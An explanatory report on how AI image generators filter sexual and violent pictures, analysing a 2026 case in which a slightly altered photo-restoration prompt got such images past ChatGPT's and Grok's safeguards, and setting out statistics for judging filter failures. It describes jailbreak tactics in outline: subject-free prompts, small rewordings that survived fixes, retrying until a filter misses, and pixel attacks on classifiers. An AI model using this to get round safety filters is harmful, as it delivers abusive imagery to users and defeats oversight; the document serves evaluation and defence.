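# How reliably image safety filters catch sexual and violent pictures when prompts vary

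## How image generators filter sexual and violent pictures

An AI image generator makes a picture from a written request (the prompt) or alters a picture that the user uploads. Most people use one as a hosted service, where the model runs on the company's computers and the user receives only the finished image. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Staff cannot check every image, so the company relies on software to block those its rules forbid, including erotic images and some kinds of realistic gore.

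In 2026, a widely shared prompt about restoring a photograph got sexual and violent pictures past ChatGPT's safeguards, and slightly altered versions still worked after a fix. The conclusions we can draw from such a failure depend on which filters were in use and what information each one received.

### The path of one request

Suppose a ChatGPT user uploads a photograph of a town square and asks for a poster for a war film set there, with wounded soldiers in the foreground. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, describes the checks that such a request goes through. A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and tests, published alongside the model. Images 2.6 followed in November. The checks and the generator's own training make up the safety stack.

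A prompt filter first checks the request, before any picture exists. Language models compare the request with OpenAI's policies, and the user gets a refusal if they find a violation. In 2025 the chat model did part of this filtering. ChatGPT makes pictures by calling the image generator as a tool, and the chat model can decline to make the call, as OpenAI explained in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025).

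If the poster request passes, it goes to the image system, where another model, which OpenAI calls the "safety reasoning model", acts as a monitor before and after generation. Before generation, the monitor checks all the text and images entering the generator, and any violation stops the process. The stack also analyses the upload and the prompt together, because a harmless photograph, most obviously one of a real person, and a harmless-looking prompt can combine into a malicious edit. In 2025, OpenAI also compared uploads with known child sexual abuse material and ran a classifier that predicts whether a photograph shows a child.

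Then the generator draws the poster. Its training counts as a layer because developers can teach a generator to avoid forbidden content. OpenAI did this with the previous version's "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), that mode tends to turn a forbidden request into a permitted picture. The soldiers in the poster might have bandages instead of open wounds.

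The output filter runs last. The monitor examines the finished image and withholds it from the user if it finds a violation. It can be hard to tell from outside which layer blocked a request, though OpenAI's error messages sometimes identify it. *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum complaining of excessive refusals, quotes an error that listed the blocking stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". Such details help outside testers because a blocked prompt and a blocked picture are evidence about different filters.

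The filter layers change from version to version. For DALL·E 3, an earlier generator, OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card* listed ChatGPT refusals, prompt classifiers, and blocklists. By March 2025, a reasoning monitor was checking the output. In April 2026, "safety classifiers" checked requests first, and by September language models did. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the product's name barely changes.

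### How the classifiers decide

An output filter is an image safety classifier, a model that judges whether a picture breaks a content policy. Sometimes it also takes the request that produced the picture as input. Developers build these classifiers in quite different ways.

Body-part detectors are the simplest filters to understand. NudeNet, a free detector that researchers often use, looks for particular parts of the body and draws a box around each one it finds. Its documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists 18 labels. Most come in pairs, such as "belly covered" and "belly exposed", and there are labels for male and female faces. Each detection gets a score between 0 and 1. Whoever installs NudeNet chooses which labels count as a violation and the score at which to act. It has no label for blood, wounds or weapons, so a picture of a massacre would pass if everyone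 in it were dressed.

Other classifiers compare the whole picture with stored concepts. They use CLIP, a model whose developers trained it to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns any picture or phrase into a long list of numbers, an embedding, and a picture of a dog ends up near the words "a dog" in the resulting space. The safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a generator with public code, works this way. Its developers did not document it, but *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reconstructs the procedure from the code:

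1. CLIP converts the finished picture into an embedding v.
2. The filter computes the cosine similarity between v and each of 17 stored concept embeddings c₁ to c₁₇. This is v·cᵢ / (|v||cᵢ|), which is higher the more closely the two point in the same direction.
3. Each concept has its own threshold tᵢ. If the similarity exceeds tᵢ for any one concept, the filter discards the picture.

The filter also compares each picture with some "special care" concepts. It does not block a picture just for being close to one of these, but it then lowers the thresholds for the other concepts, which makes it stricter.

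What a filter like this can catch depends on its list of concepts. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, tested each classifier only on the kinds of content it covers, so it tested the Stable Diffusion filter only on sexual images. Q16, another classifier built on CLIP, covers violence but not sexual content. It compares a picture with two learned embeddings, one for "morally positive" images and one for "morally negative" images. Researchers often run both Q16 and NudeNet and count a picture as unsafe if either flags it.

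The newest kind of filter is a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. A developer gives the model a picture and a written policy, and the model determines whether the picture violates the policy.

Older classifiers learn the rules indirectly. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier, which "never actually sees the safety policy", infers it from what the "unsafe" examples have in common. If the policy changes, the classifier has to be retrained. OpenAI first trained its alternative, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. Safety Reasoner now checks generated images in real time, and OpenAI can change its rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. The open-weight version, gpt-oss-safeguard, is for text, according to OpenAI's *User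 guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, so outsiders cannot use it to study the image monitor. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier built on the same principle as Safety Reasoner. Users can add a forbidden category by writing it into the policy, and can ask for a label with or without an explanation.

Checking images with a model that reads a written policy can be slow and expensive. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes for GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, to classify 1,000 images. At that price, checking one day of pictures from OpenAI's users would cost more than $10 million. Smaller models are cheaper, and Xu and colleagues report that theirs runs over 16 times faster than GPT-4o. But OpenAI wrote in 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of all computing in some of its launches. It also found that classifiers trained on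 tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform its policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard.

The wording of the instructions also matters. When Qu and colleagues only asked GPT-4V to call an image safe or unsafe, it had an F1 score of 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses violating images or flags permitted ones. Adding definitions of the forbidden categories to the instructions raised the score to 0.68 or 0.71, depending on the version.

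Image filters differ so much that one filter's failure is weak evidence about how another will perform. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three classifiers with human labels on the same 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter agreed with the humans on 59.0% of the images, where random guessing would agree on about 50%. A classifier from an earlier research project, Unsafe Diffusion, agreed on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. OpenAI counts the Moderation API among traditional classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that only models that read a policy work.

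### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many classifiers give each picture a score that rises the more it looks like a violation, and the filter blocks pictures that score above a threshold. Setting the threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose a filter examines 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are violating and 900 are permitted.

| Threshold | Violating images blocked (of 100) | Permitted images blocked (of 900) | Recall | Miss rate | False positive rate |
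|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 9 | 80% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 90 | 95% | 5% | 10% |

Recall is the share of violating images that the filter catches, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of permitted images that it blocks. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks 15 more violating images but also 81 more permitted ones. A filter can reach 100% recall by blocking every image, so recall means little without the false positive rate.

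If nearly all of the 4 billion images a week are permitted, even a filter with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly block about 40 million of them.

Companies set different thresholds for different people and places. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on its video generator, describes stricter thresholds for users who may be under 18 and for videos in the public feed. OpenAI also tuned the classifier that looks for children in uploaded photographs to label doubtful cases "child". In the company's 2025 test, it recognised 97% of the photorealistic children, but about one in five of the pictures it labelled that way showed something else. If a filter uses a model that reads a written policy, the company can also make it stricter by rewriting the policy. OpenAI says it often launches products with stricter policies and adjusts them later.

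Recall can be measured for one filter or for the whole stack. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI counts a violating image toward combined recall if either the prompt layer or the image layer would have caught it. Suppose the output filter catches 80 of the 100 violating images in the table and the prompt filter would have caught 70. Combined recall could then be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 80% if the prompt filter catches only pictures that the output filter also catches, and 100% if it catches all 20 that the output filter misses. OpenAI reported combined recall of 96% for the standard mode, compared with 87% for the image layer alone. A second filter raises recall only by catching pictures that the first one misses, so it doesn't help with a prompt that gets past both.

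### Why violence is harder to judge than nudity

Nudity is often visible in one part of an image, so a detector can put a box around it, and the rest of the picture may not matter much. However, a medical diagram and a pornographic picture can set off the same NudeNet labels, and a sexual scene can involve very little bare skin. Still, there is usually something definite to look for, and OpenAI's rule is fairly simple, since the company aims to prevent erotic images altogether.

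Violence is a matter of degree, and the software company Adobe sorts gore into three grades in its policy on violence. Mild gore has minimal blood and no dead bodies. Moderate gore includes large amounts of blood on bodies and clothing, with surface-level wounds. Graphic gore has extensive wounds and "an element of realism", whether or not the scene is fictional. No single body part determines a picture's grade, so someone has to decide how much blood is a large amount and how lifelike a painting must look to count as realistic.

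Context complicates this further, because a horror film, a news photograph from a war and a picture of surgery can all contain the same amount of blood. OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic, creative or fictional settings but tries to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence "in certain contexts". It acknowledges that harmful graphic violence is hard to separate from violence for creative, educational or documentary purposes. The war-film poster could be allowed under OpenAI's rule and still count as graphic gore under Adobe's definition.

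OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts that its staff had designed to produce violating images. The system blocked 89% of requests for sexual images and 16% of those for violence and gore. Another 83% of the violence and gore prompts produced pictures that the test counted as safe. The generator may have toned those pictures down, or the policy may allow more violence than the prompts called for. The totals do not distinguish between these explanations.

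A generated picture has no real context, such as an actual film shoot or surgical operation. If a filter is to treat a violent scene as part of a film, that context will usually have to come from the user's request. A filter that takes context into account fairly therefore has a reason to consider the prompt, even though the user writes it.

### Changing the prompt and changing the pixels

Much of the older research on fooling image classifiers changes the pixels. Qu and colleagues did this to test robustness. They started with pictures that a classifier had classified correctly and calculated changes, too small for a person to notice, that would push it toward the wrong answer. This required the classifier's gradients, which show how its output responds to a change in each pixel. They left GPT-4V out of this test because OpenAI does not release its gradients.

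A user of a hosted generator cannot carry out this attack on the output filter, because the filter checks the picture inside the company's system before the user receives it. The user does control the pixels of an uploaded photograph, but the generator draws a new picture from it, and the output filter examines the new one. Someone who runs an open model like Stable Diffusion at home controls the filter as well as the picture. A low score on a pixel test therefore shows a real weakness in the classifier, but it does not measure how often ChatGPT users get violating images.

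Users of a hosted image generator can change the prompt. The generator G turns a prompt p and a random starting point z into a picture x = G(p, z). A prompt filter checks p directly, while an output filter that receives only the picture checks x, so the prompt can affect its result only by changing what the generator draws. If two prompts produce the same picture, this output filter must give the same answer for both.

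This suggests that an output filter should be much less sensitive to wording than a prompt filter. A euphemism may get a request past the prompt filter, but if it also leads the generator to draw the forbidden thing, the output filter can detect that in the picture. This argument is good but incomplete, and it is the main reason to check pictures when prompts are already checked.

The same forbidden content can appear in many different pictures, depending on the prompt. Qu and colleagues took photographs that three classifiers had judged correctly and made versions in an increasingly strong artistic style, keeping only those with the same content. The classifiers generally did worse as the style got stronger. The experiment began with only 40 photographs, and none of the classifiers had been trained on generated images, so it may exaggerate the problem for current filters. In *Red-Teaming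 NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. They generated 36,000 violating images, varying the harmless elements of the scene, and did not edit them afterward. Classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images.

The prompt's wording may also affect the check on the finished picture directly. In April 2026 OpenAI described its monitor as a model trained to reason about content policies. By September the description had become "prompt intent and content policies". OpenAI does not say whether the monitor receives the user's request when it checks the finished picture. If it does, the filter computes something like F(x, p) instead of F(x), and two identical pictures can get different verdicts. That could help with the war-film poster or an illustration for a medical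 textbook, but a false story in the prompt could also influence the last filter without changing the picture.

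## The 2026 photo-restoration prompt and what one failure shows

By early May 2026, a prompt asking ChatGPT to restore an attached photograph was spreading on the social network X. As a joke, users sent it without attaching one. ChatGPT often made up a picture anyway, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* describes the results as weird and often scary.

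Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, examined the prompt that month. Its report, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, says that changing a word or two was enough to turn the uncanny pictures into realistic scenes of sexual abuse and extreme gore. The altered prompt named no subject. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT puede generar imágenes violentas y secuales a partir de simples prompts* (2026), the pictures became more extreme as Jim Nightingale, who ran the tests, kept adjusting the wording. The unaltered prompt had already given him highly sexualised pictures of women, so the changes may have worsened an existing problem.

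Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a professor at Lancaster University, was a little generous in calling the prompt "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction". The altered version also tried to mislead the model, judging by Mindgard's own description and by Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). A prompt filter therefore had something to detect, even though the text contained no forbidden subject.

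Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply, according to Nairametrics' summary of the BBC's reporting, *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026). OpenAI tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around the block. OpenAI did more after the BBC contacted it, and when the BBC's story came out on 18 June, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers found that further small changes to the wording still worked, and on 14 July Mindgard wrote that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix.

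OpenAI blamed part of the problem on prompts that mention an attachment when there isn't one, and was working on a change to make ChatGPT ask for the missing picture, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT found generating disturbing images from a simple prompt*. ChatGPT sometimes did something similar already. When Android Authority's reporter first tried the viral prompt, ChatGPT kept answering that no image was attached, and only a variation on the request produced pictures. Asking for the missing photograph would stop many of these requests before the generator draws anything, but it would not make the output filter better at recognising a violating image.

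The same thing had happened earlier in the year with a different technique. According to the timeline in Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), Mindgard found on 1 January that it could get sexualised images of real and invented people out of ChatGPT, and told OpenAI on 28 January. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard then changed the prompt and, according to Malwarebytes, still got concerning pictures.

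### The same prompt on Grok and Gemini

On 11 June, Mindgard found that the altered prompt also worked on Grok, the chatbot made by SpaceXAI. Mindgard reported the problem the next day, received another automated reply, and published its findings on 14 July. Grok's pictures included nudity and gore but looked more like horror films and magazine shoots, while ChatGPT's looked like crime-scene photographs or phone footage.

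Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it, although Mindgard had supplied a video of it working the previous weekend. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. That may well be true, since a generator produces a different picture each time, but a prompt that works half the time is a much bigger problem than one that works 1% of the time.

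It is also less clear that Grok's pictures broke any rule. SpaceXAI warns in its terms of service that Grok may respond with sexual situations or violence if users choose certain features or use suggestive language. This warning isn't a full content policy, and Mindgard's prompt didn't ask for sex or violence. Still, SpaceXAI might accept a picture that breaks OpenAI's rules, in which case delivering it would not be a filter failure.

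Android Authority's reporter gave Google's Gemini the unaltered request to restore a photograph, without attaching one, and it generated several images. Most were fairly harmless, but the site judged the third too severe to publish. These results suggest that a request with a missing picture is a common weak point, because the generator has to produce a subject that the user hasn't supplied. They don't show that the companies' output filters share a weakness, since each company has its own filters and enforces a different policy.

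### What Mindgard published

Mindgard doesn't give a failure rate in its July post or say how many times it tried each prompt. Infobae, Nairametrics and Malwarebytes don't give these numbers either in their accounts of its June findings. Readers therefore know about only some of the attempts that worked.

Mindgard also sells this kind of testing. In its July post, it invites companies with AI products to get in touch and says in its "key takeaways" that organisations need independent red teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses). This commercial interest may have influenced which results Mindgard published and how it interpreted them, but it gives little reason to doubt that the pictures exist. The BBC reviewed examples itself, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards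 instead of disputing the finding.

Some of Mindgard's conclusions go further than its evidence. It argues that ChatGPT's generator tends toward degrading realism and Grok's toward stylised horror, and Garraghan suggested to Axios that the models' training material could explain the difference. This might be right, but Mindgard selected the pictures it compared, and without counts we can't tell how typical they were. Nightingale's question about why such images were in the training data at all is a fair one to put to OpenAI, but it concerns the generator. A generator that readily produces violent scenes gives the output filter more to catch, but that doesn't tell us what share the filter catches.

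### Which layer failed

A delivered picture, unlike some refusals, comes with no message about the filters. The user knows only that no layer stopped it, which could have happened in several ways.

The output filter may not have run. It should have, according to the Images 2.0 card, which OpenAI published about two weeks before Mindgard's tests. But a system card describes how a system is supposed to work, and software has bugs. A check might time out and let the picture through, or an unusual request, such as one to edit a photograph that doesn't exist, might take a route that the check doesn't cover. No public evidence shows that the filter was skipped, but outsiders can't rule it out.

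Another possibility is that the filter ran and misclassified the picture. It may have failed to recognise what the picture showed. Or, if the filter also processes the user's request, the story about restoring a photograph may have affected the result. A gory picture could then pass for a historical photograph that the user already owned and wanted repaired.

The filter may also have recognised the content and let it through, either because the picture scored just below the blocking threshold or because the written rules allowed it. The rules could plausibly explain some of the gore, because OpenAI tries to prevent photorealistic gore only in some contexts. They are a poor explanation for the pictures of sexual violence, which OpenAI told the BBC its policies explicitly prohibit.

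Altered prompts still worked after the fix. Mindgard suspects that OpenAI had added "a pretty simple classifier" that recognised the prompt and had left the model's underlying behaviour alone. OpenAI's statement is consistent with this, since it mentions safeguards against a "type of prompt" and no change to how the monitor judges pictures. But Mindgard's result is also consistent with a more effective fix. If OpenAI's changes had cut the success rate of similar prompts from 50% to 5%, a tester who kept trying variants until one worked would still have reported that the problem remained. A fix that covered only the prompt would also leave unexplained why the output filter, which checks pictures whatever the prompt, let the original ones through.

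OpenAI could settle most of this from its own records, if it kept the delivered pictures and logged each check.

| Explanation | What OpenAI's records would contain |
|---|---|
| The output filter did not run | No verdict for the finished picture, or an error or timeout in place of one |
| The filter misjudged the picture | A verdict of "permitted" on a picture that human reviewers agree breaks the policy, with a score nowhere near the threshold |
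| The threshold or policy let it pass | A score just below the threshold, or a verdict based on a rule that allows the picture |
| The fix blocked only the prompt | A new rule or classifier for requests, and no change to the output filter |

It would also help to know what text the generator received. The chat model passes requests to the generator, and it may have written its own description to supply what this vague request left out. If that description was explicit, the monitor's check on incoming text failed too. If the generator received only the vague request, that check had much less to detect. The BBC's reporting identifies the chat model as GPT-5.4, but that doesn't establish whether the chat model or the generator chose the image's subject.

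The other is a rerun, in which OpenAI could put the saved picture through the same version of the filter twice, once with the user's request and once without it. If the filter blocked the picture only without the request, the prompt had influenced the last check as well as the first. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they don't have access to the filter. They could submit the picture to OpenAI's public Moderation API, but that is a different classifier, so its result wouldn't show what the filter did.

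### What the case establishes

The case proves that violating images got through ChatGPT's whole safety stack. One confirmed picture is enough, and identifying the most extreme ones as violations doesn't require a fine judgement about how much blood is too much. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the stack stops everything, and its own April test of Images 2.0 had a combined miss rate of about 4% in the standard mode.

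The failure of the fix is more informative because OpenAI had specifically said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard then got violating images with prompts that differed only slightly. Either the safeguards covered a narrower type than OpenAI's statement implied, or they covered the right type unreliably. The fix for Mindgard's earlier technique also failed on a variant, so it seems reasonable to doubt OpenAI's next announcement of this kind until someone has tested the fix on prompts its designers hadn't seen.

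This case doesn't show how often the prompt worked. OpenAI is much better placed to find out, because it could search its logs for requests that mention a missing attachment, count the pictures it delivered in response, and have reviewers label a random sample. This should be feasible, because OpenAI says it already monitors image generation both live and afterward.

We also can't tell from it which kinds of content the filters handle worst. The prompt named no subject, so the generator supplied one, and Mindgard chose which results to show. If more sexual than violent pictures got through, the filter may have been worse at catching them, or the generator may have drawn more of them. A filter that fails on this odd request might still catch a direct request for a violent scene, because a direct request gives the prompt filter more information. It also gives the output filter more information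 if that filter reads the request.

### Does it show that the output filter is weak?

Companies run an output filter on the finished picture because an innocent-looking prompt can produce a forbidden image. That happened here, and the filter missed the images. Garraghan described them to the BBC as "very gruesome, sometimes sexualised, sometimes both together". A filter that misses pictures like these is hard to trust with borderline ones.

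The failed fix strengthens this argument. If OpenAI's output filter had reliably recognised Mindgard's pictures, it would have blocked them even when the researchers used wordings that the new prompt safeguards missed. OpenAI had known about the problem since May, so it had several weeks to collect examples and improve the output filter. Variants still worked in June, which suggests that the output filter, or whatever system was supposed to run it, was unreliable.

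The main reply is that any filter used on billions of images will have some visible failures. At 4 billion images a week, a failure rate of one in a million would give users 4,000 violating images every week. Some of those users would post them, and other people would copy the prompts that had worked. Hardly anyone posts a refusal. A prompt that goes viral is therefore unusually successful, and its success is weak evidence of how the filter handles other prompts.

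A tester who can retry can also succeed even if the filter misses only a modest share of images. Suppose the altered prompt always got past the prompt filter and always produced a violating image, and the output filter missed 13% of these, as the image layer did in OpenAI's April test. The chance of getting at least one through in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. Mindgard could easily have found violating images even if the filter was working as well as OpenAI had reported.

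This reply is right about a single picture, but a company could use it to excuse any number of failures, whether 4,000 a week or 4 million. It is also a much weaker explanation for a run of failures. Under the same assumptions, the chance that five attempts in a row would all get past the filter is 0.13⁵, or about 1 in 27,000. The real chance would be higher, because pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so a filter that misses one is more likely to miss the next. But a long run would still be strong evidence that something was wrong with how the filter handled these pictures.

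Mindgard's description suggests repeated success rather than one lucky result, since Nightingale got worse pictures with each adjustment and later variants also worked. But we can't tell without knowing how many attempts he made. If he got six violating images in six attempts, the output filter was either failing on these pictures far more often than in OpenAI's test or not running at all. If he got six in fifty, the filter was doing about as well as OpenAI had said it would.

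## Telling an isolated failure from a systematic one

Researchers can find out whether a failure was a fluke by running the prompt again and counting the failures. They can do this with any filter they run themselves.

The count should be compared with an ordinary miss rate. The examples below use 3.9%, the share of violating images that ChatGPT's safety stack missed in OpenAI's April test. A failure is isolated if it reflects the ordinary rate and shares no describable cause with other failures. It is systematic if it comes from a describable family of prompts whose miss rate stays far above the ordinary rate in new trials.

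A tester has to be able to describe the family in order to write new prompts and predict that they will fail. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, found 14 such families of failures in CLIP, the model behind several of the older image filters. Their software searched for pairs of phrases that CLIP treated as equivalent although they meant different things, and a language model then described what the pairs had in common. In one family, CLIP ignores quantifiers, so it confuses a shelf with a few books and a shelf with many. Each family covered hundreds of inputs.

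### Three rates to measure

Suppose a filter fails to block a prohibited picture made from a request for a war-film poster. A tester can measure the miss rate on new runs of the same prompt, on close variants (the same scene in other words or another language), and on variants with a different subject, such as a poster for a film about a car crash.

| Fresh runs of the same prompt | Close variants | Different subject | Likely explanation |
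|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | Isolated failure |
| High | Ordinary | Ordinary | A fault tied to this exact wording |
| High | High | Ordinary | Systematic failure limited to this subject |
| High | High | High | Systematic failure tied to the film-poster framing |

*SPOT* (2026), which proposes a safety method for image generators, describes a prompt as producing a distribution of images. A single run is one draw from that distribution, so fresh runs are necessary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small language models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, at several settings for randomness. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refused, partly answered or answered) in different runs, partly because the judge was itself inconsistent. These models write text, so the percentages don't carry over to image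 filters, but running each request once would have shown none of the variation.

A high average over many variants can also hide failures concentrated in a few prompts. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports two figures for a test with ten images per prompt: the share of images that are unsafe, and the share of prompts that give at least one unsafe image. Comparing the two quickly shows whether failures are concentrated. If 5% of images are unsafe and every prompt has the same rate, about 40% of prompts will give at least one unsafe image in ten. If only 5% of prompts do, every image from those prompts is unsafe, and it's worth looking for what the prompts have in common.

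The three rates are miss rates, so the denominator is the number of violating images the generator produced, including the ones the filter blocked, which outsiders usually can't count. A user who gets 5 violating pictures and 35 refusals doesn't know how many of the refusals hid a violating picture. The user can calculate a bypass rate of 5 in 40, but calculating the miss rate requires access to the blocked pictures.

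### Leaving out the failure that drew attention

People heard about the photo-restoration prompt because it worked, and this makes the original failure useless for estimating how often it works.

Suppose 1,000 people each try a different prompt, each prompt produces one violating image, and the filter has a 3.9% miss rate for every prompt. About 39 images get through, and those are the ones people post. The filter failed on its only attempt at every prompt we hear about, but if we ran those 39 prompts again, it would catch about 96% of the new images.

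The original failure is a good reason to test a prompt, but it should not be counted in the test results. Including it distorts the failure rate most in small tests. If a tester produces four new violating images and the filter blocks all of them, the failure rate is 0 out of 4. Adding the original makes it 1 out of 5, or 20%.

Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, regulatory guidance advises against using these reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

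### Comparing one prompt with the ordinary rate

Suppose fresh runs of one prompt yield 20 violating images, and 5 get through. If each image had a 3.9% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of exactly x misses would be

C(20, x) × 0.039ˣ × 0.961²⁰⁻ˣ

where C(20, x) is the number of ways to choose x images out of 20.

| Misses out of 20 | Chance at the ordinary rate |
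|---|---|
| 0 | 45.13% |
| 1 | 36.63% |
| 2 | 14.12% |
| 3 | 3.44% |
| 4 | 0.59% |
| 5 or more | 0.09% |

The last row sums the formula from x = 5 to x = 20. It is easier to calculate as 1 − (0.4513 + 0.3663 + 0.1412 + 0.0344 + 0.0059), which is about 0.0009, or slightly less than 1 in 1,000. So this prompt is very probably harder for the filter than the average one. Whether the failure is systematic depends on the variants.

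The ordinary miss rate of 3.9% is also an estimate, based on 27 misses among 685 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 5.7%. Even at 5.7%, the chance of 5 or more misses in 20 images is only about 1 in 220.

A bigger worry is that OpenAI's figure pools every category of forbidden content. If the filter usually missed 10% of violent images and far fewer of the others, it would miss 5 or more out of 20 violent images about 1 time in 23, so the prompt might not be unusual. The right comparison is with the filter's usual miss rate for violent images, which OpenAI's card doesn't include.

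### When the prompt was one of many

The 1 in 1,000 figure applies to a prompt that the tester chose before seeing the results. Testers often try many prompts and report the worst one. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have the ordinary miss rate, and each is tested on a separate set of 20 violating images. The chance that at least one prompt has 5 or more misses is 1 − (1 − 0.00086)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 57%. With 200 prompts, it is about 16%.

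One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of prompts tested. A tester who would accept a 5% risk for one prompt would accept 0.005% for each of 1,000. A prompt would then need at least 7 misses in 20 images to count as a systematic failure. But it's simpler, and usually more convincing, to generate 20 new violating images from the worst prompt. The original calculation applies to these images because only one prompt is being tested.

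The probability that the failure was isolated also depends on how common difficult prompts are, so it is not simply 1 in 1,000. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 has a miss rate of 25% and the rest have the ordinary rate. If a tester picks a prompt at random and sees 5 or more misses in 20, the chance that the prompt is difficult is only about 40%. A second run of the same prompt would usually show whether it is.

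### Persistence and mass use

A filter gives little protection against someone who keeps trying, even if each attempt's chance of delivering a violating image is far below the 13% in the earlier example. If that chance is p and attempts are independent, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
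|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a violating image, a user has an even chance of getting one within 69 attempts. If better safeguards cut the chance per attempt to 0.1%, that number rises to 693, which might take a determined person a few days by hand and a script much less time. Limiting attempts and suspending accounts that keep triggering blocks would help. These measures do little about mass use, because 10,000 people who try a viral prompt once each are as likely to produce at least one violating image as one person who tries it 10,000 times.

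Repeating an unaltered request can work almost as well as a specialised attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent each of 160 requests to a small language model 50 times, with its randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same model and requests, the best of 17 specialised attacks had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were fairly harmless, but the result is a good reason to ask how many attempts were used to produce any bypass rate.

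The formula needs the success rate for the particular prompt, and using an average over many prompts can give a badly wrong answer. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each request its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1). In one of their simulations, the average rate is about 9% per attempt. If every request had that rate, 99% of them would succeed at least once in 50 attempts. Only about 66% would in the simulation, because the rates vary and many requests hardly ever work.

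If many requests almost never work, the 9% average has to come from others that work much more often. Users share the prompts that work, so a few reliable ones may do more harm than many unreliable ones. How success is spread across requests also affects which attack looks best. Feng and colleagues found that one method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

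### What a clean test shows

Now suppose a test finds no failures at all. The true rate could still be above zero, and the rule of three tells us how far above. If the failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A tester who runs 3,000 independent trials without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For 99% confidence, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives p ≈ 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on small medical trials, recommends the general formula because it allows the confidence level to be changed.

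Many tests are much smaller than 3,000 trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests for language models. No failures in 520 trials puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.57%. A test of this size would find no failures 59% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%, but only 0.5% of the time if it were 1%. Finding none is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1% but weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

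A single failure can be evidence of a low failure rate if we know how many trials there were. Suppose the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. One failure in 520 trials then favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because at 1% we would have expected about five failures. We couldn't infer this from a screenshot of the same failure without the number of trials.

When there are only a few failures, the usual error bars are unreliable. They are p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval works for small counts because it is calculated directly from the binomial formula. For 5 misses in 20, its lower end is the true miss rate at which 5 or more misses would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which 5 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance.

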